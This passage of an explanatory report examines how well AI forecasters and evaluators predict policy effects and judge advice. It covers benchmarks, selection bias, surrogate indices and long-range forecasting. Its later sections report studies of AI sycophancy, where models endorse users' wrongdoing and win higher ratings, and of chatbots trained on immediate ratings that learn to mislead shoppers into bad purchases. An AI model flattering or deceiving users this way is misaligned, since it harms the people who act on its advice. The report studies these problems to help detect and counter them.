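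ForecastBench is an ongoing test of this kind. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On the market and platform questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute thought the evidence was more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

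However, the human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, and the superforecasters gave them only once. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone, whereas they normally argue with one another and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection seems fair.

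Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid this problem by recruiting ten professional forecasters each season to answer the same new questions as the bots. A typical question asks how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The team of top bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of top bots, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

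### The market price in the prompt

A sharper objection to the ForecastBench scores is that, on market questions, forecasters see the market's own price from ten days before the deadline, as the superforecasters did. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, tested whether anyone improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests, which is needed because a few entries out of 527 will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median did beat the price on a test without this correction. There is a case for giving them credit, because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis.

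A market is hard to beat because its price already combines the opinions of many people with money at stake. The models' heavy dependence on that price is more worrying than their failure to beat it. On ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and a constant answer of 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would score 70.9. The baseline models lack the research tools of the top systems, so the best entries may depend on the price less. But a city's bookkeeping course has no prediction market, so an AI evaluator that is only good at adjusting prices would have no price to work from.

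This objection applies less to two of the other results. FutureEval's organizers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots, although bots that search the web may still find prices elsewhere. Vivalt's models had no web access and no price to copy, so her test is probably more relevant to policy effects than the contest with superforecasters, even though the contest gets more attention. Both mostly concern results that arrive soon, and forecasting accurately over many years is harder.

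### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

Suppose a government has a stimulus package that always cuts unemployment by one percentage point and adopts it only in recessions. Unemployment would be as follows.

| | With the stimulus | Without the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | 8% | 9% (never happens) |
| Normal times | 4% (never happens) | 5% |

Someone now asks an AI evaluator for two conditional forecasts: the unemployment rate if the government adopts the stimulus, and the rate if it doesn't. The correct answers are 8% and 5%. An evaluator that gives them will have an excellent score, because unemployment really is 8% whenever the government adopts the stimulus. But anyone who subtracts the second forecast from the first will conclude that the stimulus raises unemployment by three percentage points, when it actually lowers it by one.

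The causal effect compares the same economy with and without the policy. In a recession that is 8 − 9 = −1. The difference between the conditional forecasts mixes this with the difference between the two kinds of year:

8 − 5 = (8 − 9) + (9 − 5) = −1 + 4 = 3.

The 4 is selection bias. It comes from the government's reasons for adopting the policy and would be there even if the policy had no effect. A better forecaster wouldn't help, because the forecasts are already perfect. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, because the two cells for outcomes that never happen stay empty however many years go by.

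The same thing can happen with the city's course. If only determined people apply, an evaluator can correctly predict that participants will do better than other unemployed residents, even if the course teaches them nothing. If caseworkers send only the people least likely to find work, a useful course will look harmful.

A user could ask directly for the causal effect, and a capable model may well reason correctly about why governments adopt stimulus packages, but it would be unwise to count on this without checking. In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked models to design causal studies for policies from 744 published papers. The best model, GPT-5.1, chose the right statistical approach only 49% of the time. GPT-5.1 was also the weakest model in Vivalt's test, so newer models probably do better. The deeper problem is scoring the answer. Once a government adopts a stimulus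 package, official figures can show whether unemployment matched the forecast of 8%, but not whether it would otherwise have been 9%.

Vivalt's questions mostly avoid the problem because they are about the difference between groups in a randomized trial. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the difference estimates the treatment's effect, and someone will eventually publish that number. This is why the council's question above mentions the lottery.

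### Predicting what would have happened anyway

Most programmes don't assign places by lottery. For these, an evaluator can try to predict what would have happened to participants without the programme. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) does this for American job-training programmes, using tax records that cover all adults from 1999 to 2025. A machine-learning model predicts what each participant would have earned without the training, based on their work history, demographic details and place of residence. This prediction is called a "digital twin". If participants earn $31,000 on average and the predictions average $29,000, the estimated effect is $2,000.

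Economists have long distrusted estimates like this one because earlier ones often disagreed badly with randomized trials. The twin can match a participant only on what the records contain, and tax records don't measure traits such as determination, which can bias the estimate. Chetty and colleagues worked out how large this bias usually is by making their own estimate for each of 37 randomized trials of training programmes and comparing it with the trial's result. The typical error was about as large as that of the trials themselves, and 60% smaller than that of the simpler statistical methods earlier researchers used. They attribute the improvement to larger samples and richer data.

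They then applied the method to places and years without trials. The same programme's effects varied considerably by place and time. Programmes that placed the most people in jobs in the sector they had trained for raised earnings the most, and the gains lasted after people left those first jobs. These findings are more useful to the city than a single average, because course managers can influence job placement.

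The method still needs participants whose later earnings are already on record, so it can evaluate past courses but is of little use for an entirely new one. The error estimate holds outside the 37 trials only if the bias is similar there, and the bias could easily be larger for a course that recruits people in an unusual way. The twins also wouldn't show whether participants took jobs that other residents would have had. Chetty leads an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the analysis.

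### Futarchy, and deciding some cases by chance

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system in which governments base policy directly on conditional forecasts. Voters and their representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Speculators would then trade in two markets, one on what welfare will be if a proposal becomes law and the other on what it will be if it doesn't. The proposal would become law if the price were clearly higher in the first market, and the market whose condition was not met would then refund its traders. A government that asked AI models for the two conditional forecasts and chose the option with the better forecast would be using much the same system without the betting. Both versions need a measure of welfare that officials can calculate on an agreed date, so they can account for a hard-to-measure outcome only if someone has already found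 a way to measure it.

The selection problem threatens futarchy because a trader's bet counts only if its condition is met. A careful trader therefore predicts welfare on the assumption that the government adopts the proposal, and takes into account what adoption would reveal about the state of the economy. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight called this "Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw" and argued that such markets can reject good policies however clever the traders are. Hanson replied that the flaw is minor and arises only when the people who decide know something that the traders don't.

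In the stimulus example, if everybody can see a recession, traders compare 8% with 9% and the package looks good. The bias returns if the finance minister has confidential figures showing a downturn, because traders will then treat adoption of the stimulus as a sign of that downturn. The government can reduce the problem by publishing its figures, or by letting informed officials trade so that the price reflects what they know. Hanson seems right that these measures would often be enough when a decision follows promptly and mechanically from the prices. They are less reassuring when a council merely consults the forecasts, because councillors nearly always know things they haven't written down.

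A more dependable fix is to decide a small share of cases at random. Suppose recessions make up a quarter of all years, and the government makes a random 5% of its stimulus decisions by tossing a coin. Among those cases, unemployment averages 5% with the stimulus (8% in recessions and 4% otherwise) and 6% without it. Unemployment is therefore 1 percentage point lower with the stimulus, which is the true effect, because the coin toss is unrelated to the state of the economy.

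The forecasts must then be about the randomized decisions alone. If the government randomizes 5% of decisions but still scores forecasts against all of them, the correct conditional forecasts are about 7.7% and 5.0%, and the stimulus still appears to add 2.7 percentage points. A market would have to cancel every bet except those on the randomized decisions, and make the payoffs about twenty times larger so that traders still have a reason to do their research. In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues worked out a general scheme that can reward honest forecasts even when the forecasts guide the decision, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen and that payoffs rise as this chance falls.

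Randomizing some decisions means that a government must sometimes do what it believes is wrong, and withholding help in a recession at random would be hard to defend. If one decision in twenty were randomized, a country that makes one stimulus decision a year would also learn very slowly, because it would wait twenty years, on average, for its first randomized one. A city that renews 200 small grants a year would get ten randomized cases annually. It could choose them from the grants it was nearly undecided about, although the forecasts would then be tested only on close calls.

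## Estimating outcomes that lie years ahead

The council can score a forecast of next year's job figures when they come out, but it also wants to know how the bookkeeping course affects earnings over ten years. It will vote on renewal about ten times before it can measure that. An AI evaluator could estimate the answer sooner, either by projecting the course's early results forward based on what happened to earlier groups of people, or by forecasting the ten-year outcome directly. Projection has been fairly accurate in the few cases where researchers could compare it with actual results. The evidence on direct forecasts is thinner and more mixed, and nobody can yet run a clean ten-year test of a modern language model.

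### Projecting early results forward

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early signals into a prediction of the late outcome. The method needs two datasets. The older one records people's early signals, such as their work and earnings in the first year or so, and their late outcome. The newer one comes from the trial of the programme and records the same early signals and who got a place, but not the late outcome, which hasn't happened yet.

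The analyst uses the older data to predict the late outcome Y from the early signals S and background details X, such as age and schooling. This prediction is the surrogate index:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

It is the average late outcome of people in the older data with signals s and background x. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the trial:

estimated long-run effect = average index of lottery winners − average index of the other applicants.

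If the index is a weighted sum of signals, this amounts to multiplying the programme's effect on each signal by that signal's weight and adding up the results.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same recorded background, getting a place was unrelated to how they would have fared. The city's lottery ensures this. Surrogacy means that once we know someone's early signals and background, knowing whether they took the course would not help predict their later earnings. The heart drugs in the CAST trial violated this condition because they improved the signal but killed patients. Comparability means that people with the same signals and background have the same average outcome in the older data as in the new trial.

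Comparability is harder to believe over longer horizons, because the older data must go back at least as many years as the projection looks ahead. To project the 2027 applicants' outcomes ten years ahead, the city needs data on people whose early signals date from about 2016, when a first job in bookkeeping may have led to a very different career.

### How the projection goes wrong

Suppose that in a city's records, each extra point on a test is associated with an extra $100 a year in later earnings. A new programme raises scores by five points, so the index predicts an effect of $500 a year. But three of those points come from coaching for the test, which employers have no reason to pay for. Only two reflect real skill, so the true effect is $200 a year. The surrogacy assumption fails because a participant who scores 70 tends to earn less later than a non-participant with the same score.

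Nothing in the two data sets would reveal the mistake, because the older data has no participants in the new programme and the trial has no later earnings. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions have no testable implications in this situation, so a larger sample or a more sophisticated model wouldn't help detect it.

Adding signals can reduce the error. Suppose the city also gives a test that the trainers have never seen, and the older data supports a weight of $50 a point on each test. The programme raises the coached test by five points and the unseen one by two, so the estimate falls to 50 × 5 + 50 × 2 = $350, which is still too high, but by half as much as before.

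The same thing can happen with a signal that nobody games. People who found work quickly in the past were often unusually determined, and their determination also helped them later. A course that gets less determined people into jobs just as quickly will not give them the same careers. The index can also err in the other direction, by missing any benefit that comes through something the signals don't record, such as confidence in interviews.

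### What happened in California

In the late 1980s, researchers ran a randomized trial of Greater Avenues for Independence, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. Employment records covered the participants for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-run results for one county, Riverside, and tried to estimate them from its early results, using an index built from data on 13,725 people in three other counties. The programme had raised Riverside's employment rate among participants by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

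| Quarters of early results | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so assuming that the early effect would last would have been far too optimistic. The index's estimate was close to the true effect after six quarters. Its standard errors were also 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years, because the index leaves out later variation unrelated to the early signals.

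This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. The outcome is an average over 36 quarters, and the first six were already known. They account for 11.7 × 6/36, or about 2 of the 6.4 points. The other counties had also run the same programme in the same state at the same time. The estimate stabilises after six quarters, but an evaluator who stopped after two would have reported 3.3 points, about half the true effect.

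The estimate depended mostly on its assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The comparability assumption failed a direct test, since employment over the nine years was about one percentage point lower for people in Riverside than for people elsewhere with the same early signals. The estimate still held up, probably because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when we subtract one group's average from the other's. A gap that was wider for people with good early signals would not have cancelled out.

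*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports a broader test on nine trials in developing countries, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. Long-run outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average, which would be £500 a year if annual earnings have an SD of £10,000. Its standard errors were about half those from the actual long-run results.

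They found the underestimate with every prediction technique they tried, from simple regression to machine learning. They also found no sign that the error was smaller when the index predicted outcomes better in the older data. Better AI may therefore not fix the method, and a developer who advertises an accurate index has not shown that it estimates effects accurately.

Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound. That seems fair for a programme whose benefits the signals only partly capture, but not for one that coaches people for the test. The small standard errors don't rule out bias, since they measure only random error. For this reason, *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) leaves methods with a bias above 10% out of its main comparisons of precision.

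The remedy is to wait for the real outcome in at least a few cases. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, concludes that nobody can validate a surrogate index without some long-run experiments. One or a few are enough to check an existing index, but learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has signals. Few cities have that many. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a shared library of indices that have matched long-run results elsewhere, which would give the city a better basis for choosing signals than its own guess.

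### How well people forecast over decades

The index is no use before a programme has produced early results, and of little use for something like a new tax if there is no comparison group. In these cases the council would need a direct forecast.

The best evidence on whether people can forecast outcomes years ahead comes from a small study that began during the Cold War. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether various borders would change.

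On questions about nuclear proliferation, specialists in the subject had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for other forecasters (lower is better). The specialists also did better than a rule that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known at the time. On questions about borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters, scoring 0.097 against 0.092, and errors grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as on the nuclear questions. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead.

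So some long-range forecasting is possible, but this is weak evidence about the council's problem. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period was calm. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and none of the questions were about what a policy would change.

The council can apply one of the study's checks to an AI system by asking for both the one-year and the ten-year chance of an event and seeing whether the two are consistent. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. For example, a 5% annual chance that the largest local employer of bookkeepers closes becomes about 40% over ten years. Tetlock and colleagues found that people tended to raise their estimates too little as the period lengthened.

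### Why more capable models can do worse

A model that forecasts well over a few months may not be the best choice for longer horizons. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an important example. They had language models read reports on simulated worlds from a strategy game and forecast quantities such as population and treasury at seven horizons. For each quantity, a model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers then correlated the models' accuracy with their general capability, setting the sign so that a positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

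The rank correlation between model capability and performance was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest, where more capable models tended to do worse. The estimate for the longest horizon is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The horizons are measured in game turns, so we can't infer from them how many years ahead the reversal would come for a real policy.

The cause seems to be accelerating growth that later stops. Suppose weekly cases of a disease have been 100, 200, 400 and 800. A weaker model extends the last increase in a straight line and puts its 90th percentile for five weeks later at 2,800. A stronger model detects the doubling and puts it at 25,600. The epidemic then peaks, and the actual count that week is 500. The usual penalty for a 90th percentile that is too high is a tenth of the overshoot, which is 230 for the weaker model and 2,510 for the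 stronger one.

The stronger model's higher figure wasn't necessarily a mistake. If the doubling had continued, the weaker model would have received a penalty of 20,520 and the stronger one none. With these numbers, the higher figure is the better choice whenever the doubling has more than a 10% chance of continuing. In the game, more capable models' 90th percentiles came closer to containing 90% of outcomes, but their average scores were worse because their overshoots were so large. A hospital planning for a bad winter might still prefer the more capable models, but a treasury that budgets on the average would not.

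Two controls support this explanation. In simulated epidemics the correlation was −0.62, but in series that grew linearly before a similar crash it was +0.61. The reversal also appeared in real data on measles, house prices, hyperinflation and COVID-19, but not in data on influenza, which grows less explosively. Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. It did not help with hyperinflation, where Claude Opus 4.6 noted that prices "could also stabilize" but still followed the trend, giving median forecasts about seven million times too high.

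Yes-or-no questions can hide large errors in forecasts of amounts. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same simulated worlds, with a correlation of +0.45. Forecasts of 25,600 and 2,800 cases both imply that cases will probably exceed 1,000, and the Brier score doesn't measure how far above 1,000 each forecast is. ForecastBench uses this kind of question, so a high rank there is weak evidence that a model makes good long-range forecasts of amounts.

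Opus 4.6 was the newest model in the study and is well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may have learned to forecast breaks in trends. The course is also less exposed to this problem than many policies, because an employment rate can't double every year. The council should worry more about forecasts of house prices or of revenue from a booming industry.

### Predicting individual lives

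Another test is whether models can predict how particular people's lives will turn out. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) used a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1986. They gave models a person's earlier answers and asked them to predict that person's answer to a question in 2019, eight years after the previous round. The best of 35 models was right 65% of the time. To judge that figure, we would want to know how often a simple rule, such as repeating the person's last answer, is right.

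The researchers estimate that raising accuracy by another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power in pretraining, and they project a ceiling of 77%. The ceiling deserves less weight than the slow progress. In their data, accuracy rises by five points for every 0.36 fall in the model's loss, a measure of how little probability it assigns to the correct answers. The best model's loss was 0.9, so extending this linear trend to zero loss adds about 12.5 points, which is apparently how they reached 77%. But a model with zero loss would assign every correct answer a probability of 100% and never be wrong, so the trend can't stay linear all the way to zero loss.

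The study also covers only models of up to 70 billion parameters that had no further training after pretraining, and it excludes reasoning models and tools. Its results apply more to predicting how the teacher will feel about her work in eight years than to predicting the city's average over 100 trainees, where errors about individuals partly cancel.

### Why old questions make a poor test

The obvious way to test a ten-year forecaster without waiting ten years is to backtest it by asking it old questions whose answers we now know. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the standard precautions of setting a freeze date for each question, allowing only evidence timestamped before that date, and choosing models according to when their training data ends.

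For long horizons, the last precaution is nearly impossible to follow. A model trained on text about the past 25 years can't genuinely forecast them from 1997, because its training data already includes events such as Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests. Suppose a model would forecast correctly 60% of the time but has memorized the answers to half the questions. It will score 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%, and nobody could tell from the score alone that memorization had raised it. Removing the questions whose answers the model can reproduce only partly solves the problem, because its answers to the rest can still draw on training data about the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

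The longest clean backtest for a model therefore covers about the time since its training data ended, which is only months for the newest models. By the time today's models are old enough for a ten-year test, the city will presumably have replaced them.

Merrill and colleagues partly avoided testing models on outcomes they had already read about by using simulated worlds and by presenting real data as unlabelled numbers. But hiding the labels also removes knowledge the models could legitimately use, and restoring them lets the models draw on remembered outcomes again. When the researchers named the country and date of the COVID-19 data, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. They attribute the change to knowledge of the subject, but most of the models had been trained on text about the pandemic, so some of the improvement may come from memory.

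The surrogate index has an advantage here because an analyst decides what data goes into it. The analyst can, for example, build it from records that end in 2010 and then test it on the later results of a separate trial. This works only if the analyst also chooses the signals without looking at those results. A language model that helps choose the signals could reintroduce the leak, since it may have been trained on them.

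People who made forecasts decades ago couldn't have known the outcomes, but their forecasts are often hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that many are too imprecise to judge. It also notes that the statistics needed to check a forecast may no longer be reliable by its target date.

### Before trusting a ten-year estimate

A council that receives a ten-year estimate should first ask how well the same method predicted the effect of a similar programme whose long-run results are now known. The method must have been built without using those results. If there is no such case, nobody has measured the estimate's error, and the council should be reluctant to close or expand a course on the estimate alone.

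If there are several such cases, the council can use the size of the past misses to widen the interval. Suppose the estimated gain from an index is £900 a year, with a standard error of £300, and that in earlier programmes the estimates were typically off by £500 in either direction, beyond what chance would explain. The combined standard error is √(300² + 500²), or about £580. The 80% interval then runs from roughly £150 to £1,650, instead of £520 to £1,280. If the course pays for itself at £400 a year, there is real doubt about whether it will, because the wider interval, unlike the narrower one, includes gains below that amount.

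For a direct forecast, the council should find out when the model's training data ended and ignore any backtest on earlier events. It should ask for a full range instead of a single figure, and for an account of what would happen if the current trend broke. It should also ask for forecasts at one, two and five years along with the ten-year one. If the early forecasts turn out to be wrong, that would be a reason to discard the later ones, though accurate early forecasts wouldn't prove the later ones right.

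The city also has to make it possible to find out the answer. It should record which applicants won the lottery, specify which tax record it will use to measure earnings, and ask every applicant for permission to look up their earnings in 2037. This takes little effort at the application stage but would be very hard ten years later, especially for applicants who never got a place.

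## Judging whether advice served the person who took it

The city can eventually look up what its trainees earn, but the company whose assistant advised the teacher has no such record. Her pay alone also wouldn't show whether the advice served her, since she may care more about shorter hours or more interesting work. Researchers have tried four ways to judge advice like this.

| Method | What it shows | Wait | Main gap |
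|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot | Whether she liked the answer | Minutes | She doesn't know yet where the advice will lead |
| Rating after simulated consequences | Whether she would like the answer if a prediction came true | Minutes | The prediction may be wrong |
| Follow-up against a control group | Whether people who got advice did better on average | Weeks to years | It can't show whether the advice helped her in particular |
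| Analysis of real conversations | How the assistant and the user behaved | Days | The transcript usually ends before she acts |

### What a rating on the spot rewards

Companies mostly rely on immediate ratings because they are cheap and plentiful. *Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve users' well-being, argues that training on these ratings favours agreement and reassurance, and that companies rarely measure what happens later.

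Using more experienced raters doesn't remove the difficulty. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) recruited people who give advice at work, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches. They compared popular Reddit replies with replies from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing which was which. They ranked the AI replies higher, and the gap was wider when they were asked about long-term benefit. But the raters were guessing about long-term benefit, since nobody followed up with the people who had asked for help.

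The best evidence that ratings can mislead comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

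Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two versions of a chatbot, one that endorsed what they had done and one that disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version were more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

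Asking users whether the advice was objective, instead of whether they liked it, probably wouldn't work. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the flattering and critical versions as equally objective.

It is less clear that the flattered participants ended up worse off. Nobody heard the other side of their conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from disapproval. Still, a company that trains on these ratings risks building an assistant that would call any plan of the teacher's brave.

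### Showing the rater what happened next

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rating given at the end of a conversation can be a poor guide to whether advice helped, because it partly reflects how well the user expects things to go, and the adviser has just influenced that expectation. The paper proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for the rating.

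In the main test, a chatbot advises customers in an online shop. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications.

1. The customer questions the chatbot and buys one of three televisions, or none.
2. A language model acting as a simulator works out what happens next, for example that the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
3. The customer, who now knows this, compares the chatbot's service with another chatbot's and picks the better one.
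4. The developer trains the chatbot toward the kind of service that customers picked.

Standard training skips the second step. In both versions, a language model also played the customer, and real people took part only in a later test.

The standard method rewards what Liang and colleagues call foresight value, while their method rewards hindsight value:

foresight value = E[U | what the user believes after the conversation]

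hindsight value = E[U | what the simulator predicts].

Here U measures how well things go for the user. In the shop, U is −1 if the customer buys something that doesn't meet her requirement and 0 if she buys nothing. If her purchase does meet it, U is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by what she paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

Suppose only one television might have 8K resolution, and the real chance is 20%. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A customer given honest advice therefore buys nothing and scores 0. If a chatbot persuades her the chance is 95%, the foresight value rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and she buys it happily. The hindsight value is still −0.6, because the simulator isn't given the chatbot's claims. The lie scores 0.9 higher than honest advice under standard training and 0.6 lower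 under hindsight training.

This depends on keeping the simulator independent of the advice. If the simulator's prompt included the conversation, the chatbot could mislead the simulator too, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out. They also argue that the simulator doesn't need to be accurate, because the chatbot can't influence its errors. In one test, standard training left the chatbot with an average U of −0.71. Hindsight training raised this to 0.18 with a large simulator and to 0.12 with the chatbot's own, much smaller model as the simulator.

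However, a chatbot that can't influence the simulator's errors can still learn to exploit them. If the simulator wrongly puts the chance of 8K resolution at 70%, buying appears to be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training then rewards the chatbot for getting the customer to buy, even if it has to make false claims. A shop can avoid this by looking up the resolution, but nobody can know in advance how a career will go. If the simulator were too optimistic about life after teaching, the assistant would learn to talk teachers into leaving.

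A career also takes much longer to play out than a purchase. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping the simulation after N steps causes an error of at most γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ), where R is the range of possible rewards in one step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If the teacher gives each year 5% less weight than the previous one, γ is 0.95. Simulating only this year and the next five could then cause an error as large as 14.7R out of a possible 20R, or nearly three quarters.

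In the test with real people, 200 participants shopped with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to return the item.

| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
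| "True utility" (average U) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot, even though most buyers who used one of them ended up wanting their money back.

The "true utility" in this study depends only on whether the product had a required feature and what it cost. The researchers wrote the product descriptions, so they had the right answers in a table from the start. The study is therefore good evidence that hindsight helps when the later information is a fact someone can look up, but much weaker evidence about careers. Liang and colleagues also trained an adviser on online courses, a topic that seems closer to the teacher's case. They counted a course as a good choice if it had a listed feature the user wanted, such as career support, whether or not it led to a job.

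Real consequences could replace simulated ones. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests training models on what users later do, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. But behaviour is a biased signal too. The teacher might stay in a job that doesn't suit her because she can't afford to leave.

### Following people up against a control group

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether advice improves people's lives by asking them again two to three weeks later. In the study, 2,302 UK residents each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, asked for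 concrete steps or included personal details about the participant. About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up.

About 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobbies group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. The rate was about 65% for career conversations, which was lower than for health. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

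The advice had no detectable lasting benefit over the chat about hobbies. On a well-being score that combined ten questionnaires, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobbies group right after the conversation. By the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

People who followed advice about their problem had better well-being at the follow-up than people who didn't, but people who followed suggestions about their hobbies did better too, by at least as much. Perhaps people who act on suggestions were already more ready to change something in their lives. A company that surveyed only its own users, with no hobbies group for comparison, might well conclude from the same data that its advice works.

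The hobbies group also talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Two to three weeks is also a short time in which to judge career advice. If the assistant advised the teacher to stay one more year, she would still be in the same job whether the advice was good or bad.

To protect participants, Luettgau and colleagues built an AI judge that checked every message for harmful advice before anyone saw it. Clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors wrote the criteria and graded examples from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful), and the researchers trained a small model on these grades. It was 96% accurate at telling safe examples (0 or 1) from clearly harmful ones (3 or 4), but only 70% accurate at giving the exact grade. The 96% may overstate its accuracy, because the professionals often disagreed and the researchers removed the examples with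 the most disagreement.

The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and considered 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. The judge could detect breaches of professional good practice but not whether advice was useful. Nearly all the advice in this trial was safe, but it had no measurable lasting benefit.

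In the same trial, giving the assistant personal details about the user raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly improved their well-being at the follow-up, but not beyond the level of the hobbies group.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested personalization over a longer period. It analysed 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a survey, and the third's had no personal information. Personalization made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they regretted what they had shared or decided, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a test.

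In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful as the days passed, even when it kept no memory of them. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone in the study had the same exposure, so the random assignment tested only the effect of personalization. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that its advice is getting better because its usefulness ratings are rising. After five days, participants were also more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert, a side effect that ratings of individual answers would miss.

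### Reading real conversations

People in a trial know that researchers are watching and mostly discuss what they are asked to discuss. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. AI judges read the conversations and gave the researchers counts and anonymous summaries. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

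They were looking for disempowerment, which they define as coming to hold inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that aren't one's own, or acting against one's own values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the judges graded only the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe. If the assistant helped the teacher work out what she wanted from a job, the grade would be none. If she were handing over many of her decisions in several parts of her life, it would be severe.

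Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. This rate is low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software, where such problems hardly arise. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of problem.

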